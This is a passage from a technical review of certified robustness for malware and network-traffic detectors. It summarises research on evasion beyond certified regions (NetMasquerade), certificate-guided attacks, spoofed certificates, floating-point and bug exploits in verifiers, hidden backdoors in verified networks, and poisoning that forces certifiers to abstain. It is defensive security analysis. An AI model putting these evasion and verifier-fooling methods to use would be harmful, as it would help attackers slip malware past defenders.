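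## What happens when the attacker goes beyond the certified changes?

Certificates for files and traffic cover stated sets of changes, and nothing obliges an attacker to stay inside them. The objection that follows from this has three steps:

1. A certificate proves that no change in the set S(x) alters the detector's label for the input x.
2. The attacker only needs a version of x that still works, and many working versions lie outside S(x).
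3. The certificate therefore helps only if leaving S(x) costs the attacker something.

Let W(x) contain all working versions of the malware or network attack, and let c(x′) be the cost of making and using version x′. If x is malicious, detected and certified, evasion costs at least

min c(x′) over all x′ that are in W(x) but not in S(x).

This is a lower bound, because the detector may still flag many versions outside S(x). The easiest way to leave the set determines the bound. For example, random byte deletion certified a typical program against 137 edits. An attacker can leave the set by adding 138 unused bytes, so the guarantee forces almost no effort, although the attacker may have to add far more bytes before the label changes.

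### Which changes cost the attacker something?

| Change | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding unused bytes to a file | A larger file, which rarely matters |
| Moving or rewriting code | Special software, and tests that the program still works |
| Removing what the detector relies on | A risk of breaking the malware |
| Adding dummy packets | Extra traffic |
| Delaying packets | A slower attack |

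Adding bytes takes almost no effort, so a certificate that covers 1,000 added bytes gives little more protection than one that covers 100 against an attacker who can add a million. Monotone detectors avoid this problem because their guarantee covers any amount of added content.

How much an attacker must slow a flood to leave the certified set by delaying packets depends on how the set is defined. Suppose a flood sends 1,000 packets in one second. If the certificate covers every version that sends at least 500 packets a second, the attacker has to cut the flood's speed by more than half. If it covers only versions in which no packet is more than a millisecond late, he can leave the set by delaying one packet by two milliseconds, and the flood then takes 1.002 seconds. The rule for web floods that Flood and colleagues verified is closer to the first kind, since it covers all floods above a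 certain pace that meet its other conditions.

How much a delay hinders the attacker also depends on the attack. Delay weakens a flood, which relies on speed, but an extra second makes little difference to an infected computer that reports to its controller once an hour.

### NetMasquerade against a certified detector

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests the objection most directly. Its program, NetMasquerade, first learns from public traffic records which packet sizes and delays are typical of benign traffic, then learns by trial and error how to make malicious traffic resemble it. Each step changes the delay before one packet or inserts one dummy packet, with at most ten steps per flow. The attacker knows nothing about the detector except whether it blocks his traffic.

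NetMasquerade succeeded in 96.65% of cases on average against six detectors without certified defences, across 12 kinds of attack including scans, floods and botnet traffic. The average was 98.8% against Whisper, which analyses frequency patterns in traffic, and 97.8% against a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time.

Liu and colleagues then added BARS, a smoothing method that fits its noise to each feature, to these two detectors. They report that the attack's success rate remained high on all eight test datasets and was higher on some than without BARS. The 96.65% average equals the mean of the results for the six unprotected detectors, so it is not the rate against BARS.

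Their main explanation is that BARS certifies small changes to features, while a few changes to real packets can move the features much further. A simple example shows how. Suppose a detector reads the sizes of a flow's first ten packets, divided by 1,500, and the packets alternate between 60 and 1,500 bytes. The detector receives

0.04, 1, 0.04, 1, and so on.

If the attacker inserts one 1,500-byte packet at the front, the sequence becomes

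1, 0.04, 1, 0.04, and so on.

All ten entries change by 0.96, so the L2 distance is 0.96 × √10, or about 3.0. For comparison, the radii that linear BARS certified for attack traffic on the detector ACID averaged between 0.13 and 0.41. A small change to the traffic, such as one extra packet, can therefore be a very large change in feature space. NetMasquerade requires no information about where the certified region ends or whether one exists.

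Liu and colleagues also suggest that the random noise made the detectors less accurate, even after training on noisy data. The lower accuracy could explain why evasion became more frequent on some datasets, because their success rate counts every malicious flow that the detector misses, including those it would have missed without the attack. If noise causes a detector to miss another 5% of unaltered attacks, the reported success rate can rise even though NetMasquerade has become no better at evasion.

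Adding BARS was not enough to stop this attack, but the experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could investigate this by taking the flows that the smoothed detector flagged and certified before the attack, then measuring how far NetMasquerade moved each one. If the certificates are valid, every evasive version must lie outside the original flow's certified region. Evasions among the other flows can't be used to test the certificates because those flows had none.

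The attack needs feedback, so it assumes that the detector blocks malicious traffic and that the attacker can tell when this happens. A detector that only alerts an analyst would give the attacker much less information. When 5% of the feedback signals were wrong, the attack's success rate fell by only about 6 percentage points on average.

### Limiting inserted packets instead

Liu and colleagues suggest certifying changes to the traffic itself, for instance by bounding the number of inserted packets. They didn't test CertTA, which already certifies insertions together with padding and delays. They also suggest training on traffic with altered packets, and randomly varying the model while it is in use so that the attacker can't learn one fixed decision boundary.

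A limit on insertions fits this attack better because NetMasquerade makes at most ten changes per flow. But ten is a lot for a short flow. Take the simple scheme that deletes each packet with probability p. If 99% of the copies get the label "malicious", a certificate against ten insertions requires

0.99 × p¹⁰ ≥ 0.5.

This gives a deletion rate of at least 93.4%, which leaves only about two packets of a 30-packet flow. The researchers chose the limit of ten partly to keep the changes inconspicuous, and a real attacker could insert more. A certificate for packets therefore covers a more relevant set of changes, but it is still unclear how hard it is for an attacker to go beyond that set.

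### Can a detector resist more than its certificate covers?

A change that the certificate doesn't cover may still fail to fool the detector. Saha and colleagues tested this for DRSM, their detector, which takes a vote over fixed windows of a file. Its certificate assumes that the attacker changes one unbroken stretch of bytes. They ran nine attacks, some of which change bytes in several places or throughout the program. For each detector, they started with 200 malicious files it had flagged.

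The table gives the success rates of seven of the attacks. In six of them, the attacker had full knowledge of the model. In the other, which adds material from benign programs, the attacker used only the detector's output.

| Kind of change | Within the threat model? | MalConv | 4 windows | 8 windows | 12 windows | 24 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes added at the end | Yes | 82.5% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
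| Header extended | Yes | 98% | 72% | 78% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Start of header overwritten | Yes | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Bytes placed in gaps between sections | Partly | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Material from benign programs added | Partly | 24% | 4% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Code moved elsewhere in the program | No | 89.5% | 42% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Instructions replaced with equivalents | No | 18% | 9.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |

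Moving code is outside the threat model, but the attack's success rate still fell from 89.5% against MalConv to 42% with four windows and 1% with 24. Saha and colleagues suggest that voting weakens such attacks because the altered bytes end up in different windows, so the attacker has to reverse several votes instead of one decision. The certificate doesn't count this resistance because it assumes the worst case, in which every window the attacker alters changes its vote.

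The two header attacks, by contrast, are within the stated threat model but succeeded in 41.5% to 78% of cases with four or eight windows. They could succeed because a certificate covers only files with a large enough majority of malicious votes. The start of the header lies within the first window, so overwriting it can reverse only one vote. Since ties count as malicious, one vote can change the label only if the original vote was tied. The detector must therefore have flagged at least 41.5% of the test files on a tie, whether it used four or eight windows. These files were never certified against a change in even one window.

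DRSM's proof doesn't cover the shift that a longer header causes, so some of those evasions may involve files that appeared certified.

The results for 24 windows look excellent, but the attack that added bytes at the end could add only 10 KB, which can touch at most two windows. With almost no effort, an attacker could append more than a megabyte to a 250 KB program and fill most of the windows that had contained only padding. The attack that added material from benign programs is some evidence that larger additions might fail too, but it was weak in this test, fooling even MalConv in only 24% of cases.

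Second, every attack in the table succeeded on the same share of files, two out of 200. This may be because windows with only padding vote "malicious" and, in short files, outvote the windows that contain the program. If so, the detector would also flag short benign programs, and part of its apparent robustness would come from false alarms. Repeating the attacks with every detector set to the same false positive rate would test this.

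Their comparison with a non-negative version of MalConv shows that robustness also depends on how developers implement a defence. Appending bytes to the file evaded this version in 23.5% of cases, although added bytes should never lower the score of a properly monotone detector. Saha and colleagues describe a version that restricts only the last layer's weights, and their MalConv ends in softmax, either of which could break the guarantee.

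Li found that his smoothed language-model detectors for network traffic also resisted changes beyond the certified range. He attacked them with flows designed to fool a different model, changing each controllable feature by up to 0.15. For flows with 14 or 25 such features, the combined change can exceed the largest radius his method could certify at the noise level he used. The attack succeeded in only 8.6% of cases on CIC-IDS-2018 and in none on HIKARI-2021.

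This attack was probably far from the strongest possible. On HIKARI-2021, it succeeded in 1.6% of cases with a limit of 0.05 but less often with a limit of 0.15, even though the looser limit permits all the same changes. An attack designed for the smoothed detector would be a more demanding test.

### When the certificate and the attack use different distances

An attacker can also leave a certified region without making any large change, because the certificate and the threat model may measure distance differently. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise usually certifies an L2 radius, while many threat models limit the change in each feature separately (an L∞ limit).

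Since a change of ε in all d features has an L2 distance of ε√d, an L2 radius R covers it only if

ε√d ≤ R, or equivalently ε ≤ R/√d.

With a radius of 0.5 and 25 features, ε can be at most 0.5/5 = 0.1. The table shows how quickly the permitted change shrinks.

| Features that change equally | Largest change in each, for R = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 2,381 | 0.01 |

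The last row is for a malware detector with EMBER's features. If the attacker changes a single feature, the L2 certificate covers a change of up to 0.5, whereas an L∞ certificate of 0.1 would cover a change of only 0.1.

The choice of distance also affects how strong a result looks. In Li's datasets, an L2 radius of 0.05 covers a change of only 0.010 to 0.013 in each feature the attacker controls, if all of them change at once. Covering a change of 0.05 in all of them requires a radius of 0.19 to 0.26. The next table compares certified accuracy at the smaller and larger radii.

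| Dataset and model | L2 radius of 0.05 | Change of 0.05 in every controllable feature |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | 75.6% | 65.5% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 64.9% |

In five of the six cases, certified accuracy drops by between 4 and 17 percentage points. Li acknowledges the mismatch and treats the right-hand column as the main security result. He leaves a direct L∞ certificate for this kind of smoothing as an open problem. Such a certificate would remove the need for conversion, but real attackers could still change a feature by more than 0.05.

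### Do certificates raise the attacker's costs?

Supporters of certified defences can accept all of this and reply that no defence has to stop every attacker. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that no model can provide absolute protection and say they aim to make attacks harder. If a certificate rules out the cheapest attacks, criminals have to spend more or choose another target.

This is a reasonable argument, but it needs evidence that the remaining attacks take more effort. DRSM's tests measure how often attacks succeed, not how much effort they take. Forcing an attacker to add 100 KB instead of 1 KB makes the change a hundred times larger but may take him no extra work. A defence that forces him to rewrite and retest his program could add days of work, at least until someone automates the process.

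NetMasquerade is an example of how little effort an attack can take. Learning the patterns of benign traffic took about 75 hours of computing, which an attacker can do in advance. Adapting to a particular detector typically took about an hour and 1,000 to 2,000 test flows. Against a detector called NetBeacon, NetMasquerade reached 35.6% of its final success rate with 200 test flows, 70.4% with 500 and 88.9% with 1,000. Its changes hardly affected the bandwidth of the two floods that Liu and colleagues examined, so the floods lost little of their force.

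These figures for the attacker's effort come from detectors without certificates. If BARS makes attacks harder, NetMasquerade should need more test flows, more changes per flow or a slower attack to reach the same success rate against a detector that uses it. Running the same experiment with and without BARS would test this.

Comparing attack success rates is misleading when each detector starts with a different set of detected malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore sets all detectors to the same false positive rate and attacks only the files that all of them detect. It also reports how much unaltered malware each detector catches and how much computing the defence takes. However, the shared files are those the detectors recognise most confidently, so evasion rates for malware in general could be higher.

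That method measures the defender's costs, but the same approach could measure the attacker's:

1. Set the detectors with and without the certificate to the same false positive rate.
2. Select malware or attack traffic that both detect.
3. Let an attacker who knows the defence try to evade each detector with increasing budgets of time, queries and damage to the attack.
4. Count only altered versions that still work, and compare the budgets needed to reach the same success rate.

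The certificate has made evasion more expensive if attackers need ten times the budget to evade the certified detector as to evade an ordinary one, but if attacks start to succeed against both at the same budget, it has only changed which attack criminals use. The closest measurement comes from the cost-aware trees for Twitter spam, which cost 10.6 times as much to evade as an ordinary detector, but their developers had chosen the costs themselves.

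Researchers should also divide the effort an attack takes by the number of times the attacker can use the result. An hour spent adapting to a detector adds only about a third of a second per flow if the attacker then disguises 10,000 flows.

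## Can attackers use or defeat the certificate itself?

NetMasquerade evaded smoothed detectors without using their certificates. The four other kinds of attack described below exploit the certificate or the program that computes it, but only one of them makes the certificate false.

| What the attacker does | Is the certificate true? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uses certified radii to guide a search | Yes | The attacker finds smaller evasive changes, and finds them faster |
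| Obtains a certificate for a wrong label | Yes | The defender mistakes a stable label for a correct one |
| Exploits rounding errors or bugs | No | An evasive change exists inside the stated region |
| Makes the certification program abstain | Yes, where it issues one | The fallback receives more inputs than it can handle |

### The certificate as information

A certified radius shows an attacker where evasion can't succeed. Suppose a detector flags an input and certifies the label to a radius of 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know this may waste time on smaller changes, all of which must fail. Cullen and colleagues designed an attack that uses certificates in two ways:

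- While the label is still correct, each step of the search goes beyond the regions already certified.
- Once the label is wrong, the certificate for the wrong label shows how far the change can safely shrink. If the altered input is 1.2 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can move it back to just over 0.9 and still get the wrong label.

Neither use contradicts a certificate. The attack relies on the certificates being true, because a false one could make it skip changes that work or shrink a change too far.

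Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers protected by Gaussian smoothing. They compared it with several other attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly follows the gradient. The table gives the median L2 size of the successful changes and the share of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Dataset and noise level | Median change, with certificates | Median change, PGD | Success, with certificates | Success, PGD |
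|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 91% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 96% | 99% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 1.14 | 2.05 | 63% | 82% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.43 | 3.42 | 52% | 91% |

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack found the smallest change for 87% of images, although its median change was only about 10% smaller than PGD's. It was also about four times as fast, taking 0.53 seconds per image compared with 2.17.

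The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. The new attack succeeded less often, and each attack's median covers only the images it fooled. If the new attack failed mainly on difficult images, that alone would lower its median. The paper also reports that the new attack found the smallest change for 84% of images at σ = 0.5. That can't be 84% of all the images PGD fooled, because the new attack fooled only 63% of all images and PGD fooled 82%.

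In these tests, the attacker knew the noise level σ and could compute gradients of the smoothed classifier. An attacker who has the model can compute the certificates himself, so the results don't show how much an outsider gains when a company publishes its certificates.

### Does secrecy help?

Cullen and colleagues recommend that companies release only the predicted label. If a company hides the radius but publishes the share of votes for each label, anyone who knows σ can still calculate the radius from those shares. The attack also beat the other attacks when the attacker had only an estimate of σ.

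Another reason not to publish a malware detector's radii is that attackers can use them like scores. If an attacker alters a file and sees its radius fall from 137 bytes to 60, he knows the change has brought him closer to evasion. Attacks that need scores therefore become possible even if the company hides the detector's actual score.

Secrecy does not fully prevent the attack, because an attacker can train a surrogate model on the labels he receives and compute certificates for that model. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect that needing a surrogate would make the attack much harder and require more resources, but they did not test how well their remedy works. The attack on Google's file-type detector Magika succeeded less than half as often with one substitute model as with the real one, which suggests that withholding a model can help.

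This advice is compatible with the principle that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works. A company can design and test its detector on the assumption that attackers know everything, and still not send them a radius for every file they submit. It can also publish certified accuracy on a test set, which buyers need to compare products and which reveals little about any particular file.

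A monotone detector guarantees that added content never lowers a file's score. There is less need to keep this guarantee secret, because it is the same for every file and an attacker who knows it learns only that adding content won't help.

### Does the smallest change matter for malware?

Cullen and colleagues treat the size of a change as a proxy for how easily someone could detect it. This is reasonable for images, but an attacker who can add a megabyte of unused bytes to a program gains almost nothing by adding only 900 KB, a 10% reduction like the one on CIFAR-10.

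The method also changes features freely, and many of the resulting feature vectors match no working program. Edit-distance certificates avoid this problem because they apply to the file's bytes. If a file is certified benign within a radius of ten edits, the attacker can remove any ten of the bytes he added and the file will still pass, but he has little reason to do so after adding thousands.

Small changes matter more when each one weakens the attack or takes work to test. Suppose a certificate covers every version of a flood that sends at least 500 packets a second. An attacker who knows this limit can start by trying 490 packets a second. Without it, he might slow the flood to 100 and lose most of its force. The same applies to code changes that he has to test one by one. The certificate could help him find the evasive version that weakens the attack least or takes the least work, although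 he would still have to check that the detector lets it through.

The speed of the search may help an attacker more than the size of the change it finds, because fewer failed attempts mean fewer suspicious files or flows for the defender to notice. Cullen and colleagues measured computing time on image classifiers, so their results don't show how many queries an attacker would save against a malware or intrusion detector.

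### Certified wrong answers

A wrong label can be certified, because a certificate shows only that the label is stable. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that searches for altered images that get wrong labels with large certified radii. It makes smooth changes across a whole image, such as lightening or darkening large areas, while limiting shifts in colour. The image still looks natural, but the total change is much larger than the certified radius of the original.

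In one example, a smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered image and certified the wrong label to a radius of 0.24. The radius for the original image was only 0.13. Ghiasi and colleagues call such certificates "spoofed", but they are valid, because the classifier does give the same wrong label to everything within 0.24 of the altered image.

The table compares the average certified radii of ordinary and altered images.

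| Dataset | Noise level σ | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average, but this is not true for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. This may be because they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet image, to save computing time. Even the smaller radii are far from zero, so a defender can't detect these images by checking for a missing certificate.

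This matters if a company uses radii to decide which files to inspect. Cullen and colleagues expect an input with a radius of zero to attract attention, so they count an attack as successful only if the altered input has a positive radius. A company that inspects only uncertified files would miss both these inputs and those of Ghiasi and colleagues.

Malware authors may find it easier than image attackers do to get a wrong label certified, because they don't have to keep the change inconspicuous. For example, a detector might divide a file into 24 windows, classify each one, and label the file by majority vote. An attacker could add material from benign software to a short malicious program until the file fills all 24 windows. If the three windows with the original program are classified as malicious and the other 21 as benign, the detector labels the file benign and certifies that label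 against changes in up to eight windows. Genuine software with 17 benign votes and 7 malicious ones would be certified against changes in only four, so the malware would have the stronger certificate.

The simplest remedy is never to treat a large radius as evidence that a benign label is correct. Developers can also make large radii less common for benign labels, as Huang and colleagues did for random byte deletion by lowering the share of malicious votes needed to flag a file. The detector can still certify some wrong labels.

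### Rounding errors inside the certified region

The proofs behind most certificates assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so they round many results. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, the certificate is false.

For example, a linear detector might label an input malicious if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The input (1, 1) is 1/√2 from the boundary, or 0.7071068 to seven decimal places. A program that rounds to five places reports a radius of 0.70711. An input 0.707108 from (1, 1), directly toward the boundary, is then inside the reported radius but is labeled benign.

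Real programs keep many more digits, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) still found adversarial examples in such rounding gaps. The attack moves the input towards the nearest part of the decision boundary, then searches the neighbouring floating-point numbers for one that changes the label. It assumes full access to the classifier and the certification program, but it doesn't need a specially built model or input.

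The attack was tested in two ways, because the measured size of a change can also contain a rounding error. The easier test counts a change as inside the radius if its size, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is within the radius. Under this test, the attack succeeded in over half of cases against random linear classifiers. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it succeeded in up to 23% of cases against a linear classifier and up to 15% against a neural network. Under the stricter test, which requires the change's true size to be within the radius, success rates were lower but not zero. The stricter results are better evidence of false certificates, because some changes that pass the easier test may lie just outside the radius.

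Many of these errors are too small to matter for real files. The perturbation sizes of some adversarial examples differ from the certified radius only around the 13th decimal place, and attackers can't adjust a file that finely. A byte count changes in whole numbers, and adding one byte to a two-megabyte program shifts a byte proportion by no more than about one part in two million. But the rounding errors that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, so developers can't assume they are always negligible.

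Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error can depend on the number of features and operations in the model. Jin and colleagues showed that attacks remained possible even after they subtracted 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic instead. The program computes a lower and an upper limit for every result, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lower limit as the radius. The reported radius may be slightly too small, but rounding can't make it too large.

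Certificates based on counting votes are less exposed to this problem. A detector with 24 windows compares two whole numbers, which a computer can do exactly. Rounding inside the neural network doesn't affect the proof as long as the same window always gets the same vote. Gaussian smoothing needs more care because its noise and radius formula both use floating-point numbers.

### Verifiers that attackers can mislead

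Complete verifiers can also make rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, on 32 images and on versions of them very close to the limit of robustness. MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the originals but none of the borderline versions.

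CROWN's looser bounds left a margin that absorbed the rounding errors, so an incomplete verifier can be safer in borderline cases even though it certifies fewer inputs. But this protection isn't guaranteed. The researchers also built a network with unusual weights for which an incomplete verifier made a false claim.

An attacker who supplies the model can cause much larger errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) shows an attack that exploits how the order of additions can change a floating-point result. For example, an ordinary computer that calculates 10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gets 0, because the 2,020 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. Subtracting the large numbers first gives the correct answer, 2,020.

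Their network contains a calculation of this kind. In use, the network adds the numbers in an order that preserves the small one, but the verifier loses the small number and so analyses a network that behaves differently from the real one. MIPVerify wrongly certified all 8,500 versions of the network that the researchers tried, with each of three optimisation programs.

Such a network can hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In the study, the trigger was a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner of an image. For malware, it could be a short sequence of unused bytes, which an attacker can add without breaking the program. A company that buys a detector and verifies it before use could miss such a backdoor.

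The simplest version of the network is easy to spot because its weights are very large. Zombori and colleagues made it less obvious by spreading the large values over 20 or 50 layers, and MIPVerify still certified almost all of these networks. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but the researchers expect that others are possible.

A more accurate verifier wouldn't fully solve the problem. If it analyses the network with exact arithmetic but the company runs the network with rounding, the proof may not hold for the deployed network. Zombori and colleagues argue that exact verification has to model every detail of how the deployed network computes, which makes verification considerably harder.

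### Certification programs with their own proofs

Programming mistakes can be worse than rounding errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit such mistakes.

They examined an earlier certification program by Leino and colleagues that relies on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the "malicious" score exceeds the "benign" score by 3, and this difference can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. The label then stays the same for any input change smaller than 3/4, or 0.75. If the program wrongly computes a bound of 2, it certifies a radius of 1.5, twice what the correct bound proves.

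Tobler and colleagues found three flaws that attackers could exploit:

- For networks with very small weights in some layers, a bug made the Lipschitz bound much too low. An attacker who supplies the model could use this to make it look robust.
- The program certified any input for which all the scores are equal, at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so even a tiny change can alter its label. An attacker needs only knowledge of the model to search for such an input.
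- Rounding could reduce the bound to zero for networks with extremely small weights, which also led to certificates of unlimited size.

To demonstrate the bug in the Lipschitz bound, Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier in a way that barely changed its real robustness. The program then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified to a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most about 13% of the test images could have been robust to that distance.

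Even without these bugs, the program's method wasn't sound, because it approaches the correct Lipschitz bound from below and can produce too low a value if it stops early. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the bound from above. They wrote the new program in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. It uses exact fractions, so its own calculations contain no hidden rounding errors.

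The table compares the new program with the earlier one on classifiers trained for this kind of certification. The last column gives the time the new program takes to compute the Lipschitz bounds, which it does only once for each model.

| Dataset | Certified radius | Certified, new program | Certified, earlier program | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 17 minutes |
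| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% | About 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 19 hours |

The machine-checked program certifies almost as many images as the earlier one, so for these models, using sound code lowers certified robustness only slightly. After the initial calculation, each certificate takes about eight milliseconds.

However, the program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that networks normally add at each layer). It could handle small malware detectors that read a fixed list of features, if their developers left out the bias terms, but it could not handle MalConv. The restriction also reduces accuracy on harder tasks. The CIFAR-10 classifier labelled only 57.7% of unaltered images correctly.

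The proof also assumes that the network itself uses exact arithmetic, whereas a company would run it in floating point. Tobler and colleagues' program removes the known errors in computing the certificate, but it doesn't prove that the deployed detector computes its labels exactly as the specification assumes. They leave this problem to future work.

### Forcing the certification program to abstain

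A company may accept a detector's label only if it comes with a certificate, and send other files to a fallback such as dynamic analysis or a human analyst. An attacker can try to overload the fallback. Suppose the detector normally can't certify 10,000 files a day, and the fallback can handle 20,000. If an attacker sends 50,000 more files a day that the detector can't certify, the company has to delay 40,000 files a day or accept their labels without a certificate.

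Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, used backdoors to make certification fail. When an input contains the trigger, the network may still label it correctly, but the certification program can no longer prove that the label is stable. The attacker either controls the training process or adds a few malicious examples to the training data. Poisoning 1% of the data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because their inputs lack the trigger, and the existing backdoor defences the researchers tried had little or no effect.

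A sound certificate remains true under this attack, because the program abstains when it can't find a proof. But certification results from before deployment become misleading, because a detector may be certified on 90% of ordinary test files but on almost none that contain the trigger.

Malware writers could plausibly add examples to training data, since many datasets include files that users have submitted to scanning services. Poisoning 1% of a million training files would take 10,000 files, which is a lot for one person to submit unnoticed but feasible for an automated campaign. The attacker would also have to make sure that the detector's developers selected his files for training.

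An attacker may not need a backdoor. Any input close enough to the decision boundary lacks a useful certificate, so an attacker who can produce many such files could have a similar effect. Lorenz and colleagues studied only backdoors, so their results don't show how difficult this would be. Some detectors would send many files to the fallback even without an attack. If a company used DRSM with 24 windows and required certificates against runs of altered bytes up to 80 KB long, the fallback might have to handle almost half of all files.

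Other kinds of system can also have a valid guarantee and still perform poorly. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) proved in *Shielded Analysis* that a safe defence strategy exists for two versions of a simulated five-host network. Under adaptive attack, however, the defender kept an average of 22.7% of the hosts clean in one version and 80.7% in the other.

An attacker's gain from making a malware detector abstain depends on how the company using it handles uncertified files. If the company lets them through, forcing an abstention is another way to evade the detector. If it blocks them, every benign file without a certificate becomes a false alarm. Sending uncertified files to a slower scanner avoids both problems only while that scanner has enough capacity.

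## What does certification cost in daily use, and how long does it last?

Certified detectors often raise more false alarms than ordinary ones, and many need more computation. Most certificates apply only to the version of the detector they were computed for, so a retrained detector usually needs a new one.

### False alarms

Suppose a company scans a million files a day and 0.1% of them are malicious. A false positive rate of 0.1% on the 999,000 benign files produces 999 false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces 9,990. If the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 malicious files, about half of its alarms are correct at the 0.1% rate, but only about one in twelve at 1%. At five minutes per alarm, checking the false alarms alone would occupy about ten full-time analysts at the 0.1% rate and more than a hundred at 1%.

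The company can't work out these numbers from a detector's accuracy. A program that labels every file benign would be 99.9% accurate here and detect no malware. Test sets with equal numbers of malicious and benign files avoid that problem, but accuracy on them doesn't determine the false positive rate. DRSM, which classifies a file by a vote over fixed windows of it, was 90.2% accurate with 24 windows on a roughly balanced test set. Its false positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 20%, which at the upper end would mean almost 200,000 false alarms a day.

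Certified accuracy has the same weakness. A program that labels every file malicious never changes its label, so its certified accuracy on a balanced test set is 50% at any radius. DRSM with 24 windows reached 54.0% against changes to up to 80 KB of consecutive bytes. DRSM is far better than such a program on unaltered files, but its certified accuracy alone wouldn't show this.

Huang and colleagues provide more useful figures for RS-Del, their detector based on random byte deletion. They fixed the false positive rate at 0.5% and measured how much malware the detector missed. Chen and colleagues report false positive rates for their PDF detectors but didn't set them to a common value. The table applies these rates to the company's 999,000 benign files.

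| Detector | False positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PDF network | 0.07% | 699 |
| RS-Del, 99.5% of bytes deleted | 0.5% | 4,995 |
| PDF network trained for changes in one subtree | 0.56% | 5,594 |
| PDF network also trained for insertions in all 42 subtrees | 1.89% | 18,881 |

None of the three robust detectors meets the 0.1% false positive limit common in malware detection. The PDF rates are rough because the test set had only 2,698 benign files.

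A detector can also rank attacks well and still miss most of them at a realistic threshold. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested intrusion detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. One detector, built with the decision-tree method XGBoost, was trained without port scans. A random port scan scored higher than a random benign flow about 95% of the time, but the detector caught only 10% of the scans. Most scans scored lower than the most suspicious 1% of benign flows, which determine the threshold.

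Rates from test data may also be too optimistic for live networks. Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, found that the standard intrusion datasets are less complex than even simple benchmarks in other fields. He adds that companies rarely use learned intrusion detectors because they doubt the detectors will be reliable under changing conditions.

### Computing time

RS-Del classifies 1,000 shortened copies of each file to choose a label and another 4,000 to certify it. At a million files a day, the classifier would run five billion times, or almost 58,000 times a second. Each run takes less computation than usual because a copy keeps only 0.5% of the file's bytes, but the 5,000 copies together contain about 25 times as many bytes as the file. Using fewer copies would reduce the computation but also lower the largest radius the method can certify.

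The company could skip the 4,000 extra copies for files that need no certificate, but it would still need the first 1,000 because the guarantee applies only to the vote. It also can't safely let a fast, uncertified detector clear most files first, since an attacker would then only have to evade that detector.

Other methods require quite different amounts of computation. DRSM's windows don't overlap, so classifying all of them takes about as much work as reading the file once. Li's method runs a large language model 200 times for each flow. Monotone detectors need no extra runs, nor do networks that a verifier has checked for every possible input before deployment.

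The table shows the time for one input and for a million inputs on the same machine, calculated from the times Wang and colleagues measured on the intrusion detector Kitsune.

| Method | Time per input | Time for a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with linear BARS | 0.014 seconds | 4 hours |
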